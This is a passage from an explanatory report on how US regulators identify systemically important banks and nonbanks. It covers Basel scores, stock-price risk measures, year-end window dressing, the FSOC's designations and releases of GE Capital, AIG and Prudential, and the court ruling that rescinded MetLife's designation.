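| Northern Trust | 120 | 56 |

A $250 billion threshold would cover Capital One and TD's US business, each with less than a seventh of State Street's score. It would miss Northern Trust, another custody bank, which had the ninth-highest score among the US companies. State Street had $256 billion in assets in September 2016, but Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's plot shows it just under $250 billion at year-end, so a strict test would have covered it on the first date but not the second. The 2018 law covers State Street at either size because it is a G-SIB, which Northern Trust is not.

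The Office also ranked the companies with a contagion index, which multiplies three quantities:

- the share of the bank's liabilities that other financial institutions hold
- the bank's net worth
- its "outside leverage" (assets tied to nonfinancial borrowers, divided by net worth) minus one

The product of the last two factors is the bank's outside assets minus its net worth. The index therefore estimates what other financial institutions would lose if the bank's outside assets became worthless. A bank with $100 billion of outside assets, $10 billion of net worth and 20 percent of its liabilities owed to other financial institutions would have an index of $18 billion.

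The contagion index also ranks banks differently than asset size does. Capital One was 10th by assets but 30th on the index, while Santander's US company was 28th by assets and 10th on the index. HSBC's US company ranked just above State Street. Both the Basel score and the contagion index therefore support the case against relying on assets, although they rank many mid-sized banks differently from each other.

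### Where to draw the line

Even with a better ranking, regulators must still choose the score at which stricter rules apply. The Cleveland Fed described 130 as a natural dividing line, with a large gap between the scores above and below it. The gap makes disputes over borderline banks less likely, but it does not show that banks below it can fail safely.

Federal Reserve researchers Passmore and von Hafften estimated how much extra capital banks would need to avoid a public bailout in a severe crisis. According to Money and Banking's summary, their work implies a cut-off score between 16 and 52, which would designate between 12 and 22 of the 40 US companies, compared with eight now.

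The prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a bank defaulting on its debts, also suggest a low threshold. Low prices can mean that investors expect the government to rescue the bank. In a 2015 working paper, researchers at the Office of Financial Research controlled for credit quality and how easily the swaps traded, and found that this discount began somewhere between $50 billion and $150 billion in assets. The discount reflects investors' expectations of a rescue, so it may not match the harm a failure would do.

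IndyMac, Countrywide, National City and GMAC all collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis with well under $250 billion in assets. Of the 27 US companies the Office ranked, the four largest banks received the most bailout money. GMAC, which later became Ally Financial, received the fifth-largest amount, though it was only 15th by assets in 2016.

The amount of bailout money a bank received is at best a rough measure of its systemic importance. The Treasury's main program capped each bank's funding at a share of its risk-weighted assets, so large banks could receive more simply because they were large. The amounts also depended on how weak a bank was, which the Basel score deliberately leaves out.

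### What stock prices add

The Basel score is a formula that supervisors agreed on, and too few G-SIBs have failed to test it properly. Some economists have therefore built measures from stock prices, which reflect what investors currently think about a firm. One of the best known is SRISK, which researchers at New York University developed. It estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis:

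**SRISK = required capital ratio × (debt + equity left after the crisis) − equity left after the crisis**

Equity here means the market value of the firm's shares. The researchers estimate how far that value would fall if the whole stock market fell sharply, and they usually set the required ratio at 8 percent.

Suppose a bank has $900 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion, and a crisis would halve the share price. The bank would then have $50 billion of equity but need 8 percent of $950 billion, or $76 billion, so its SRISK, the shortfall, is $26 billion. A bank with twice as much debt and equity would have an SRISK of $52 billion. A third bank, with the same $1 trillion total as the first but $850 billion of debt and $150 billion of equity, would have $75 billion of equity after the same crisis and need $74 billion, so it would have no shortfall. SRISK therefore increases with size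 when the ratio of debt to equity stays the same, but a large bank with enough capital can have none.

The Office of Financial Research found in September 2016 that Wells Fargo, with $1.9 trillion in assets, had an SRISK of zero, as did U.S. Bancorp and PNC. State Street ranked sixth. The Office attributed the zeros to the banks' relatively steady share prices.

CoVaR, a measure from economists at the New York Fed and Princeton, gives more weight to size. It compares how much the financial system could lose when a firm is in distress with how much it could lose when that firm is in its normal state. Total assets are the most important factor behind a high CoVaR. On the same date in 2016, the four banks with the highest CoVaR ranked in the same order as they did by total exposures, with Wells Fargo fourth.

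SRISK and CoVaR give different results for Wells Fargo partly because SRISK depends on how well a bank could survive a crisis, while CoVaR measures how the financial system does when the bank is already in trouble. Neither is likely to detect the kind of importance that put State Street on the G-SIB list, because stock prices contain little information about who else could take over a custody business. Economists also cannot calculate these measures for the US subsidiaries of foreign banks, which have no separately traded shares. And if a regulator designated firms by SRISK, their status could change with the stock market, so these measures are more useful for checking a designation list than for making one.

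### How banks respond to a known test

Once regulators publish a threshold, banks have a reason to stay below it. Under the original Dodd-Frank rules, crossing $10 billion in assets brought stress tests and a cap on debit card fees, and crossing $50 billion brought enhanced prudential standards under section 165.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of regulation from how banks bunched just below asset thresholds. They reasoned that a bank will give up profitable growth only if crossing the threshold would cost it more. The costs they found were substantial but well below the banks' own estimates. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2022), in *Accounting-Based Thresholds and Growth Decisions in the Banking Industry*, also found that asset thresholds influenced how banks close to them in size chose to grow.

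A bank that stays at $49 billion all year is smaller than it would otherwise have been, but it can still take more risk within that limit. Money and Banking cites a 2015 study for the Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, in which regional banks below $50 billion often had systemic risk scores as high as those of banks between $50 billion and $250 billion. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz feared that a $250 billion threshold would allow the same pattern among larger banks.

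The Basel score has allowed an easier kind of avoidance. Banks have reported many of its indicators as they stood on the last day of the financial year, so a bank could shrink those parts of its business in late December and rebuild them in January, a practice known as window dressing.

A bank can easily shrink its balance sheet on 31 December by declining to renew its repos for a night or two. In a repo, one party borrows cash against securities and agrees to buy them back, usually the next business day. ECB (2023) figures for 22 large European banks show repo volumes falling sharply at year-end, and repo rates fall as well. Money market funds and other investors that normally lend cash to banks overnight then have fewer places to put it and earn less.

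Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower systemic-importance score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

But banks may shrink at year-end for other reasons, such as slower trading over the holidays or taxes and fees that depend on the year-end balance sheet. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* therefore compares banks' year-end behaviour before and after 2016, when the surcharges took effect and a lower score began to save banks capital. It uses quarterly data on 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022 and concentrates on repos and derivatives, where window dressing is easiest. Research by the Basel Committee attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing,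 according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

Industry groups dispute how much this matters. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest US banks, objected that the evidence covered one of the 13 indicators and only three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. The Institute of International Finance (2024), a global bank lobby, argued that banks have little chance of manipulating a relative score because no single indicator has much influence on it. It also asked for further study before any change.

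The arithmetic partly supports the lobby. Suppose a bank scores 232 and holds 5 percent of the sample's derivatives. If it alone cuts them by a tenth at year-end, its score falls by only about 3 points, to 229. But that lowers its surcharge from 1.5 to 1 percent, so with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets it would need €2.5 billion less capital. If all the other banks make the same cut, its share stays at 5 percent and its score doesn't change. Window dressing matters most for banks just above a surcharge threshold, so its average effect across all banks can be small even if it is a serious problem at a few.

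### The Basel Committee's response

The Basel Committee answered in March 2024 with *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation that called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report the affected indicators as averages over the year. The Committee considered daily, month-end and quarter-end figures and preferred daily ones, because a bank can still window-dress its month-end figures. Both industry groups opposed daily averages.

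In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body endorsed a wider review of the method's governance and transparency (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). In October the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing and began consulting on the review.

Averaging makes window dressing much less effective. A three-day cut in derivatives lowers a daily average over the year by less than 1 percent of the cut. To get a meaningfully lower score, a bank would have to do less of the business for most of the year, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage. The section 165 threshold already uses a four-quarter average of total assets. Window dressing is therefore a stronger argument against measuring banks on a single day than against using many indicators, though more indicators give a bank near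 a cut-off more choices about what to shrink.

### Using size as a first screen

Total assets are still much easier to measure than the Basel score. Anyone can find the figure on a published balance sheet, and a bank would struggle to misstate it for long. The Basel score requires 13 indicators from every bank and a data review each summer, and the latest reporting instructions run to 59 pages. The Basel Committee notes that correcting one bank's data also affects every other bank's score, because it changes the totals used to calculate them.

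The Basel Committee uses size to limit reporting. Banks with more than €200 billion of exposures must publish their indicators even if they are outside the scoring sample. Raising that threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 banks from this requirement, about 60 percent of those outside the sample that must now publish, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

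Regulators could use the same approach in the rules themselves, with a low asset threshold to decide which banks to examine and a score to decide how strictly to treat them. European regulators already do something similar, using a modified version of the Basel score to identify "other systemically important institutions" among banks that are not G-SIBs. The first list, in 2016, had 173 banks, of which 131 had to hold extra capital. The Office of Financial Research recommended a similar system for the second tier of US banks, with better measures of substitutability and fuller data on foreign banks' US branches.

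Cecchetti and Schoenholtz backed a proposal under which banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets would start under the strict rules, and could leave by showing on an agreed set of indicators that they were safe. The 2018 law instead left the Federal Reserve to justify applying stricter standards to those banks. Putting the burden on the banks would give them a reason to reduce risks that supervisors can verify, and would make it harder for them to challenge the Federal Reserve in court. The proposal would still need indicators that capture the right risks, as the case of Silicon Valley Bank shows.

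## How did the Council choose the four nonbanks it designated?

The Council also used size as a first screen for nonbanks, but it then judged each company individually instead of giving it a score. It published this method in April 2012 in *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), a rule with guidance attached. Under that guidance, the Council designated American International Group (AIG) and GE Capital, the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE), in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014. The Council voted to replace the guidance in December 2019, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020).

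### The numerical filter

The Council used a three-stage process. In Stage 1, it looked for companies with at least $50 billion in total assets that also met at least one of five other thresholds. The amounts below come from the guidance printed in *12 CFR 1310* (2015), the federal regulations on designation.

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total assets (required) | $50 billion |
| Credit default swaps that other parties have written on the company | $30 billion face value |
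| Derivative liabilities (what the company would owe on its losing contracts) | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Leverage | Assets equal to 15 times equity |
| Debt due in under 12 months | 10 percent of assets |

The $50 billion figure matched the threshold that the Dodd-Frank Act then set for banks. The Council excluded insurers' separate accounts when calculating the two ratios. These accounts hold investments for particular customers, and the insurer's general creditors cannot claim them.

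The Council tested several of the thresholds against the 2008 crisis. It found, for example, that the leverage threshold would have caught Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lenders Countrywide and IndyMac. This is weak evidence that the thresholds would catch the next firm to fail, because the Council already knew which firms had collapsed when it set them.

The Council estimated that fewer than 50 nonbanks met the thresholds, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. Meeting the thresholds led only to further study, so a company that grew from $49 billion to $51 billion in assets took on no new obligations and avoided the sudden jump that banks face at their thresholds.

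The Council considered weighting the measures by importance. According to the rule's preamble, it preferred plain thresholds because companies could check them for themselves and because they required fewer subjective assumptions. Companies above the thresholds could expect a review, but the Council also kept the right to examine companies below them.

### From the filter to a vote

In Stage 2, the Council studied the remaining companies using public information and data that other regulators already held. If a company seemed to deserve a closer look, the Council told it that it was under consideration. In Stage 3, the Council collected confidential information from these companies, usually through the Office of Financial Research, and examined how hard each one would be to wind up in bankruptcy. It could then vote to propose a designation. The company could ask for a private hearing before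 a second vote made the designation final, and could challenge the final designation in court.

The Council sorted the statute's ten factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether other firms could quickly take over its services) concern how much damage a company's failure would do. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny concern how vulnerable the company is to failing. The Basel score for banks leaves out this vulnerability.

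Because these categories describe a company but not how its trouble would spread, the Council also used three "transmission channels". In the exposure channel, the company's creditors, trading partners and investors lose so much that they get into difficulty themselves. In the asset liquidation channel, the company has to sell assets quickly, prices fall, and other firms with similar assets take losses or have trouble borrowing. In the critical function channel, the company stops providing a service that others depend on and cannot readily replace.

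The Council assumed for this exercise that the company was close to insolvency or default, that the financial industry was already under stress, and that the economy was weak. Those assumptions make a large difference because a failing lender can usually find buyers for its loans in a calm market, but in a crisis the likely buyers are short of cash too. The harm also had to be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy.

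Companies that commented on the draft asked for limits on this judgement. Insurers argued that they had little leverage or short-term debt and that customers could easily replace their products. Asset managers argued that they were unlikely to threaten the financial system. The Council refused to exempt any industry. It also declined to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation, because the statute did not list cost as a factor. MetLife later challenged that decision in court.

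The Council says in the preamble that a designation decision cannot be reduced to a formula. Deciding without one let it take account of differences between, say, an insurer and a finance company. But it also meant that a company could know all its own figures and still not know whether the Council would designate it.

### GE Capital, step by step

The Council's reasoning is easiest to follow for GE Capital, because *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) explains both the company's designation and its later release.

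At the end of 2012, GE Capital had $549 billion in assets, 11 times the Stage 1 minimum. It needed to reach only one other threshold, and its $269 billion of unsecured long-term debt alone far exceeded the $20 billion threshold for all debt. It was well below the leverage threshold. Its $466 billion of liabilities left about $83 billion of equity, so its assets were less than seven times its equity.

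The main facts fit the six categories as follows:

| Category | GE Capital in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Size | $549 billion in assets |
| Interconnectedness | $43 billion of commercial paper, mostly held by large financial institutions; $49 billion of credit lines from 54 institutions |
| Substitutability | One of the largest lenders to mid-sized companies and in consumer credit and aviation |
| Leverage | Assets about 6.6 times equity |
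| Liquidity risk | $98 billion of short-term funding against $57 billion of highly liquid assets |
| Existing scrutiny | Already under Federal Reserve supervision because it owned a savings bank |

The exposure channel ran mainly through commercial paper. GE Capital was the largest issuer in the United States, though it had only 3.3 percent of the market. Many of the buyers were money market funds. If GE Capital defaulted, several of these funds might be unable to keep their shares at one dollar, and investors might run from the funds as they did in 2008. The funds would then buy less commercial paper from all issuers, including large banks.

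The asset liquidation channel also began with GE Capital's short-term funding. Besides the $98 billion, GE Capital had $44 billion of long-term debt due within a year. If no lender had renewed and every depositor had left, it would have needed $142 billion. Its liquid assets and credit lines came to $106 billion, and drawing on the lines would have put some strain on the banks that provided them. It would have had to cover the other $36 billion by selling loans or cutting back its lending. The Council's concern did not depend on such an extreme case, because GE Capital held many of the same kinds of assets as the largest banks, and even a partial sale in a bad market could have lowered the value of the banks' holdings.

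The critical function channel mattered less. GE Capital financed more than 243,000 commercial customers and 57 million American consumers, and the Council thought losing this credit during a recession could hurt borrowers. It treated that loss as a factor that could worsen the harm from the other two channels.

GE Capital would also have been hard to wind up because its businesses, spread across many countries, lent to one another and shared services. It was already supervised, but the Council decided that designation would give the Federal Reserve useful extra powers. Nine members voted for designation and none against, according to the Council's resolution (2013), and the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recused herself.

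### Why the Council designated the insurers

AIG had about $550 billion in assets when the Council designated it, Prudential about $700 billion and MetLife about $900 billion. Insurers rely much less than GE Capital on money that lenders can refuse to renew. Their largest obligations are to policyholders, most of whom have no reason to demand cash on a particular day.

Many life insurance and annuity customers can cash in their policies early. If enough of them lost confidence in an insurer at once, it would have to sell corporate bonds and other investments to pay them. The Council based its case for designating AIG and Prudential mainly on this asset liquidation channel and on the exposure of creditors and trading partners. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018) describes the worry about Prudential as a domino effect on asset values. AIG was also the only candidate that the government had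 rescued in 2008.

No voting member opposed AIG's designation, but the vote on Prudential was seven to two. The dissenters were Edward DeMarco, acting head of the agency that regulates the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Roy Woodall, the Council's independent insurance expert. Woodall argued that the Council had imagined a run by policyholders that did not fit how life insurance works and had given too little credit to state insurance regulation.

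This objection has considerable merit. Customers who cash in a policy early often pay a penalty and lose coverage that may be expensive to replace, and insurers can often delay payment for months. The Council replied that an insurer that delayed payments might alarm other insurers' customers. Neither side could settle from experience how customers would behave, since no American life insurer as large as Prudential had ever faced such a run. The Council had outvoted its only voting member who specialized in insurance on this question.

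All these designations used the distress ground in section 113. The Council has never designated a company on the activities ground.

### How three of the companies left

The Council must review every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal standard. Rescinding a designation takes the same two-thirds vote as making one. MetLife ended its designation by winning a lawsuit. The Council rescinded the other three through these reviews, after the companies had changed by very different amounts.

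| | GE Capital | AIG | Prudential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year released | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Total assets, at designation and at release | $549 billion, $265 billion | About $550 billion, about $500 billion | About $700 billion, over $800 billion |
| Main change | Sold most of its lending businesses and replaced its short-term funding | Sold some businesses and cut debt and derivatives | The Council's assessment |
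| Vote | Unanimous | 6–3 | Unanimous |

**GE Capital** had the clearest case for release. In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and keep the parts that supported its industrial business, such as aircraft leasing. GE Capital had disposed of about $272 billion of assets since 2012, including Synchrony, its American consumer lender. Its commercial paper fell from $43 billion to $5 billion, and by the end of 2015 no money market fund held any. Its liquid assets rose to $77 billion, more than its short-term funding and long-term debt due within a year combined.

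Some of the risk had moved to GE. GE now guaranteed or had taken over nearly all of GE Capital's debt, which protects creditors as long as GE is sound. GE Capital could also still borrow indirectly from 44 financial institutions through a credit line from its parent. The Council acknowledged both points and the difficulty of winding up a company that still operated in many countries. It still voted unanimously to release GE Capital, according to Cadwalader's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation Of GE Capital* (2016).

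Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision to rescind GE Capital's designation showed that designation was a "two-way process", as quoted in Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. On this view, designation gives a company a reason to become safer. But GE gave commercial reasons for selling: a worse climate for large finance companies that depend on wholesale funding, good prices for the assets, and a better fit with its industrial business. Tougher regulation may have been part of that climate, but it is hard to say how much. The Federal Reserve issued GE Capital's stricter standards in July 2015, three months after GE announced the sales, in *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Reporting Requirements to General Electric Capital* (2015).

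AIG had changed less. Since 2013 it had sold its aircraft-leasing business and mortgage insurer and reduced its debt and derivatives, but it was still about nine-tenths of its former size. The Council had also become less pessimistic about how policyholders would behave. The American Action Forum points out that the Council had already re-evaluated AIG several times and kept the designation.

Critics thought AIG had changed too little to justify its release. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, accepted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis, but argued that it was not a fundamentally different company. Three agency heads, including the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, voted against the release, according to Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017).

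The change of administration only partly explains AIG's release. Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve, voted for it along with several Trump appointees, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). The release would have failed without her vote. In *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen* (2017), she also defended the original designation, saying that regulators had "acted sensibly" after the crisis.

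The Council's minutes record six votes for release, three against and one recusal, by SEC chair Jay Clayton. The law requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving". Six is exactly two-thirds of the nine who voted but less than two-thirds of ten, so the release was valid only if Clayton did not count.

Prudential's release is the hardest to justify by changes at the company, which had grown since 2013. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said a detailed analysis had found no "significant risk" that Prudential could threaten financial stability (Insurance Journal, *Treasury Erases 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Label on Prudential*, 2018). The Council concluded that Prudential's failure would be unlikely to bring down the financial system, though it could cause serious problems for firms that dealt with it in derivatives or securities lending (ThinkAdvisor, 2018). The Council voted unanimously to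 release the company (Regulation Tomorrow, *The last SIFI falls*, 2018).

In *The Last SIFI*, Kress called the release of Prudential unwise and illegal. A 2018 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog sets out the argument. The Council admitted that Prudential had grown and expanded its risky activities, so releasing it amounted to saying that the 2013 Council had made a mistake. But when the Council adopted its procedures, it committed to focusing its annual reviews on material changes. On this reading, it was not free to reverse an earlier judgement merely because it now disagreed with it.

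The legal part of this argument is less certain than the practical part. Under the rule, the Council must rescind a designation if a company "no longer meets" the standard, which suggests that something must have changed. But companies can also use the annual review to contest whether their distress could threaten the system at all. If the Council could never correct an error, a wrongly designated company would have to change its business to escape designation. But if the Council can reverse itself whenever its members see the evidence differently, companies have less reason to reduce their risks, since they can wait for new members.

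A full public analysis would have helped answer the critics, because outsiders could have compared it with the 2013 reasoning. But the Council redacted parts of its explanation to protect confidential information, and Banking and Finance Law Daily noted that the redactions concealed some of the Council's reasoning.

Melvin Watt, who had opposed AIG's release, voted to release Prudential but argued in his published statement (2018) that the Council should test a company against both legal grounds before designating or releasing it. He thought Prudential would have passed on the activities ground too.

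### How much did size matter?

Having $50 billion in assets was not enough for designation, since dozens of companies had that much and the Council designated only four. GE Capital's release is stronger evidence of this. In 2016 it still had more than five times the minimum assets and far more than $20 billion of debt, so it would have met the Stage 1 thresholds again. The Council released it anyway, while Lew was still chair, and focused mainly on who lent to GE Capital and how quickly they could withdraw their funding. The later releases are weaker evidence of why the Council designated AIG and Prudential, because many of its members had been replaced by then.

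Size still mattered after Stage 1. The guidance lists total assets among the measures for both the exposure and the asset liquidation channels, but warns that balance-sheet size may give an incomplete picture of the risk. Including size makes sense because a forced sale of bonds will move the market only if the seller has a great many of them. GE Capital's shrinkage also counted in its favour, and every company the Council designated had more than ten times the minimum assets. A $60 billion finance company as dependent on commercial paper as GE Capital would have passed the filter, but its paper would have made up a much smaller part of what money market funds held. The Council would have found it much harder to argue that the company's failure could damage the whole economy.

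## Why did a court rescind MetLife's designation?

MetLife was the only one of the four designated companies to challenge the Council in court. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation on 30 March because the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. She did not decide whether MetLife was systemically important, or whether regulators should choose firms by size or by activity.

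### The Council's case against MetLife

MetLife was the largest publicly traded insurer in the United States. Until 2013 it owned a bank, so the Federal Reserve supervised the whole group as a bank holding company. Soon after MetLife gave up that status, the Council told the company it had reached Stage 3, the in-depth part of the 2012 process. Over the following year, staff from the Council's member agencies met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9–1 on 18 December to designate MetLife.

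All nine heads of federal agencies voted to designate MetLife. The Council's independent insurance expert, the only dissenter, shared some of the concerns about MetLife's activities but thought the majority had misjudged the effects of the company's distress and what state regulators could do about them.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council set out its reasons for designating MetLife in a 341-page decision and defended them in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016). It was most worried about money that MetLife's customers and trading partners could withdraw quickly.

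| What MetLife owed | Amount | Why the money could leave quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received for lending out securities | About $30 billion | Borrowers could return the securities and ask for their cash |
| Funding agreements, a form of debt that insurers issue | Over $30 billion | Some were short-term, and some let holders demand early repayment |
| Guaranteed investment contracts, which pay clients a promised rate of interest | Almost $50 billion | Clients could generally withdraw at any time |
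| Life insurance and annuities | Over half of $275 billion in liabilities | Customers could cash in their policies, $50 billion of them with little or no penalty |

MetLife's securities lending was one source of risk. It lent out securities such as government bonds and received cash as security. It invested the cash in riskier investments that would take longer to pay back. If many borrowers returned their bonds at once, MetLife would have to repay their cash, possibly by selling those investments at a loss.

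The Council concluded that trouble at MetLife could spread through two of its transmission channels, exposure and asset liquidation. It also thought that state insurance regulators could not contain the damage, because each oversaw only some of the group's subsidiaries. MetLife's representatives conceded at the hearing that state regulation was not designed for the purposes of the Dodd-Frank Act.

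### What the court could review

Under section 113, a court can ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". A judge applying this standard must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. But the agency has to consider the relevant factors and explain its reasoning. If it changes an earlier policy, it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, though it does not have to prove that the new policy is better. Collyer took this rule about policy changes from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*.

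MetLife first argued that the Council had no power over it because it was not a nonbank financial company. To count as one, a company must get at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities or have at least 85 percent of its assets related to them. MetLife had more than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue abroad. It claimed that foreign insurance was not a financial activity, partly because the legal definition refers to insuring "in any State". If that were right, MetLife would have met neither threshold.

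Collyer rejected the argument. She held that the foreign business qualified under another part of the definition and that the foreign assets were in any case "related to" financial activities. The Council had pointed out that in 2000, when MetLife sought to register with the Federal Reserve as a financial holding company, it certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. If MetLife had won on this point, the Council could not have designated any insurer with enough foreign business, however dangerous its failure might be.

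Judge Collyer left many of MetLife's other arguments undecided. The two-page *Order* (Collyer, 2016) granted judgment on only two of MetLife's claims and part of a third.

### Did the Council have to assess how vulnerable MetLife was?

The Council wrote in its 2012 guidance that three of its six categories (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny) "seek to assess the vulnerability" of a company to financial distress. But in the MetLife decision, it used all six to assess what MetLife's distress would do to others. Collyer found the two positions "undeniably inconsistent".

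The Council replied that assessing a company's vulnerability is different from estimating how likely it is to fail, and that it had never promised an estimate. Collyer called this distinction "facile". She pointed to the guidance, which described highly leveraged, lightly supervised companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress.

That sentence only weakly supports her view. It means that such companies tend to be fragile, and the Council could say so without committing itself to estimate the odds that any one of them would fail.

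Collyer had a stronger argument about how the Financial Stability Oversight Council had used the three categories. The Council stressed on appeal that it had examined each of them in detail and had found, for instance, that MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers. But it used this finding mainly to assess the effects of distress, arguing that a distressed MetLife would have to sell more assets, and sell them faster. In its guidance, the Council had also promised to assess how easily the company could become distressed.

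The Council could have avoided the problem by saying that it had changed its mind. It had a good reason, since the 2008 crisis had shown how badly regulators predict which firms will fail. Instead, its lawyer told Collyer, "Our position has been consistent all the way along." He also argued at the hearing that even if the Council's position had changed, it had explained the change when it objected to an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer thought this argument came too late. She also noted that the quoted words came from a passage about what the statute required, not about the guidance.

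The Council had the better argument on the statute. Congress did not mention the likelihood of distress in section 113, and elsewhere in the Act it referred to companies that may pose risks "in the event of" their distress or failure. The Council also quoted Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who told Congress in 2009 that AIG had failed to protect itself against "a very unlikely event". A regulator required to show that failure was likely might well have passed over AIG in 2006.

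Collyer held only that the Council, having adopted an assessment of vulnerability in its guidance, could not drop it without explanation. She did not rule that the Act requires one. MetLife argued in its *Brief for Appellee* (2016) that the Act itself requires the Council to consider vulnerability.

The law professor Jonathan Macey took a middle position in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2015). He argued that the Council need not find distress probable, but should study how it could plausibly happen at the company instead of relying on highly unlikely scenarios. This is sensible because the consequences depend on how the distress starts. An insurer that loses money slowly on its bonds may have years to adjust, while one that loses its customers' confidence overnight has to sell assets at once.

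The Council also pointed out that none of its three earlier designations had included an estimate of likelihood, and that MetLife had read the public explanations of them. That weakens MetLife's claim to have relied on the guidance, though the Council had not explained the omission in those designations either. The Council also complained that Collyer had ignored the then well-established rule that courts should accept an agency's reading of its own regulations unless that reading is plainly wrong. This argument might have been its best chance of winning on appeal, because the words "seek to assess the vulnerability" are open to more than one reading.

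### Exposures are not losses

Under the guidance, the harm to financial markets or lending also had to be severe enough "to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Collyer held that the Council had assumed such damage without showing how it would occur.

Collyer's main example was $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements. The Council wrote that if MetLife became distressed, the holders of these securities, including investment funds and large banks, "could sustain losses". It did not estimate the losses or work out what the holders would do next. Collyer found similar statements, also without loss estimates, throughout the Council's discussion of exposures.

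The holders would together lose about $6 billion if they eventually recovered 80 cents on the dollar, and the full $30.6 billion if they recovered nothing. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." To predict whether either loss would damage the economy, the Council would need some idea of who held the securities and how much loss each holder could bear.

The dispute over collateral raised the same problem. MetLife argued that the Council should subtract $48.7 billion from its exposure figures because some creditors held collateral they could sell if MetLife did not pay. The Council refused, reasoning that creditors who sold their collateral would push down prices and hurt everyone else who owned similar assets. On that reasoning, collateral reduced the danger in the exposure channel only by increasing it in the asset liquidation channel.

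Collyer replied that if this were so, the Council should have concluded that MetLife was a threat through asset sales but not through exposures. Instead, the Council claimed that MetLife was a threat through both, without having "actually quantified" either one.

A simple case shows what each side got right. Suppose a bank has given MetLife $100 million in cash and holds securities worth $100 million as collateral. MetLife defaults, and the bank sells the securities in a falling market for $95 million. The bank loses $5 million, and other owners of the same securities see their value drop by 5 percent. Both kinds of harm can occur together, as the Council said. But a gross exposure figure counts the bank's full $100 million, so adding the harm from selling the collateral to that figure overstates the damage.

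On appeal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council argued that the exact figures did not matter. It had estimated the exposure of institutions and investors in capital markets to MetLife at $183 billion, and MetLife's estimate was $90 billion. The Council thought even $90 billion was enough to threaten the system. It compared this figure with US economic output, of which $90 billion was about half of one percent, and with the $50 billion in assets that then triggered stricter rules for banks.

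Neither comparison is very helpful. The bank threshold measures everything a bank owns rather than what others would lose if it failed. The Council's brief also described the $90 billion as losses that MetLife had acknowledged could occur, although the Council had written in its original decision that its exposure estimates were not estimates of expected losses. The lawyers treated exposures as losses, the mistake Collyer had identified.

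The Council had stronger evidence than this. It had found that if MetLife defaulted on its funding agreements, up to 65 money market funds could "break the buck", meaning their shares would fall below one dollar, as the Reserve Primary Fund's did in 2008. If so, total losses are a poor guide to the danger, because even small losses at these funds could start a run. Collyer did not discuss this finding.

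She also said little about the Council's analysis of forced asset sales, which took up 85 pages of the decision and an appendix. The Council says that it modelled their effects quantitatively, which seems to conflict with her statement that it had quantified neither channel. Her criticism is much more convincing for exposures than for asset sales.

The lawyer Steven Lofchie also criticized the Council's reasoning, calling it "frequently long on generalizations and short on specific analysis" in a comment in the Center for Financial Stability's *Treasury Secretary Defends FSOC’s Designation of MetLife*. On securities lending, for example, he thought the Council had described the business in general without showing that MetLife's lending was especially risky.

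The Council also argued more broadly that nobody can forecast a financial crisis in such detail. The largest American insurers to have failed had less than $15 billion in assets and fewer than 500,000 policyholders, while MetLife had 90 million customers, so past recovery rates were a poor guide. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had made a similar point about AIG in 2009, when he warned Congress that looking only at its trading partners' direct losses would understate the danger.

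This is a good argument against demanding a single precise number, but a weaker one against asking for a range. The Council could have estimated losses under a mild and a severe scenario, said which holders would be in trouble in each, and explained why it thought the severe one was bad enough to justify designation. Bank supervisors do something similar every year in their stress tests, which also use hypothetical crises.

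### The legal ground the Council did not use

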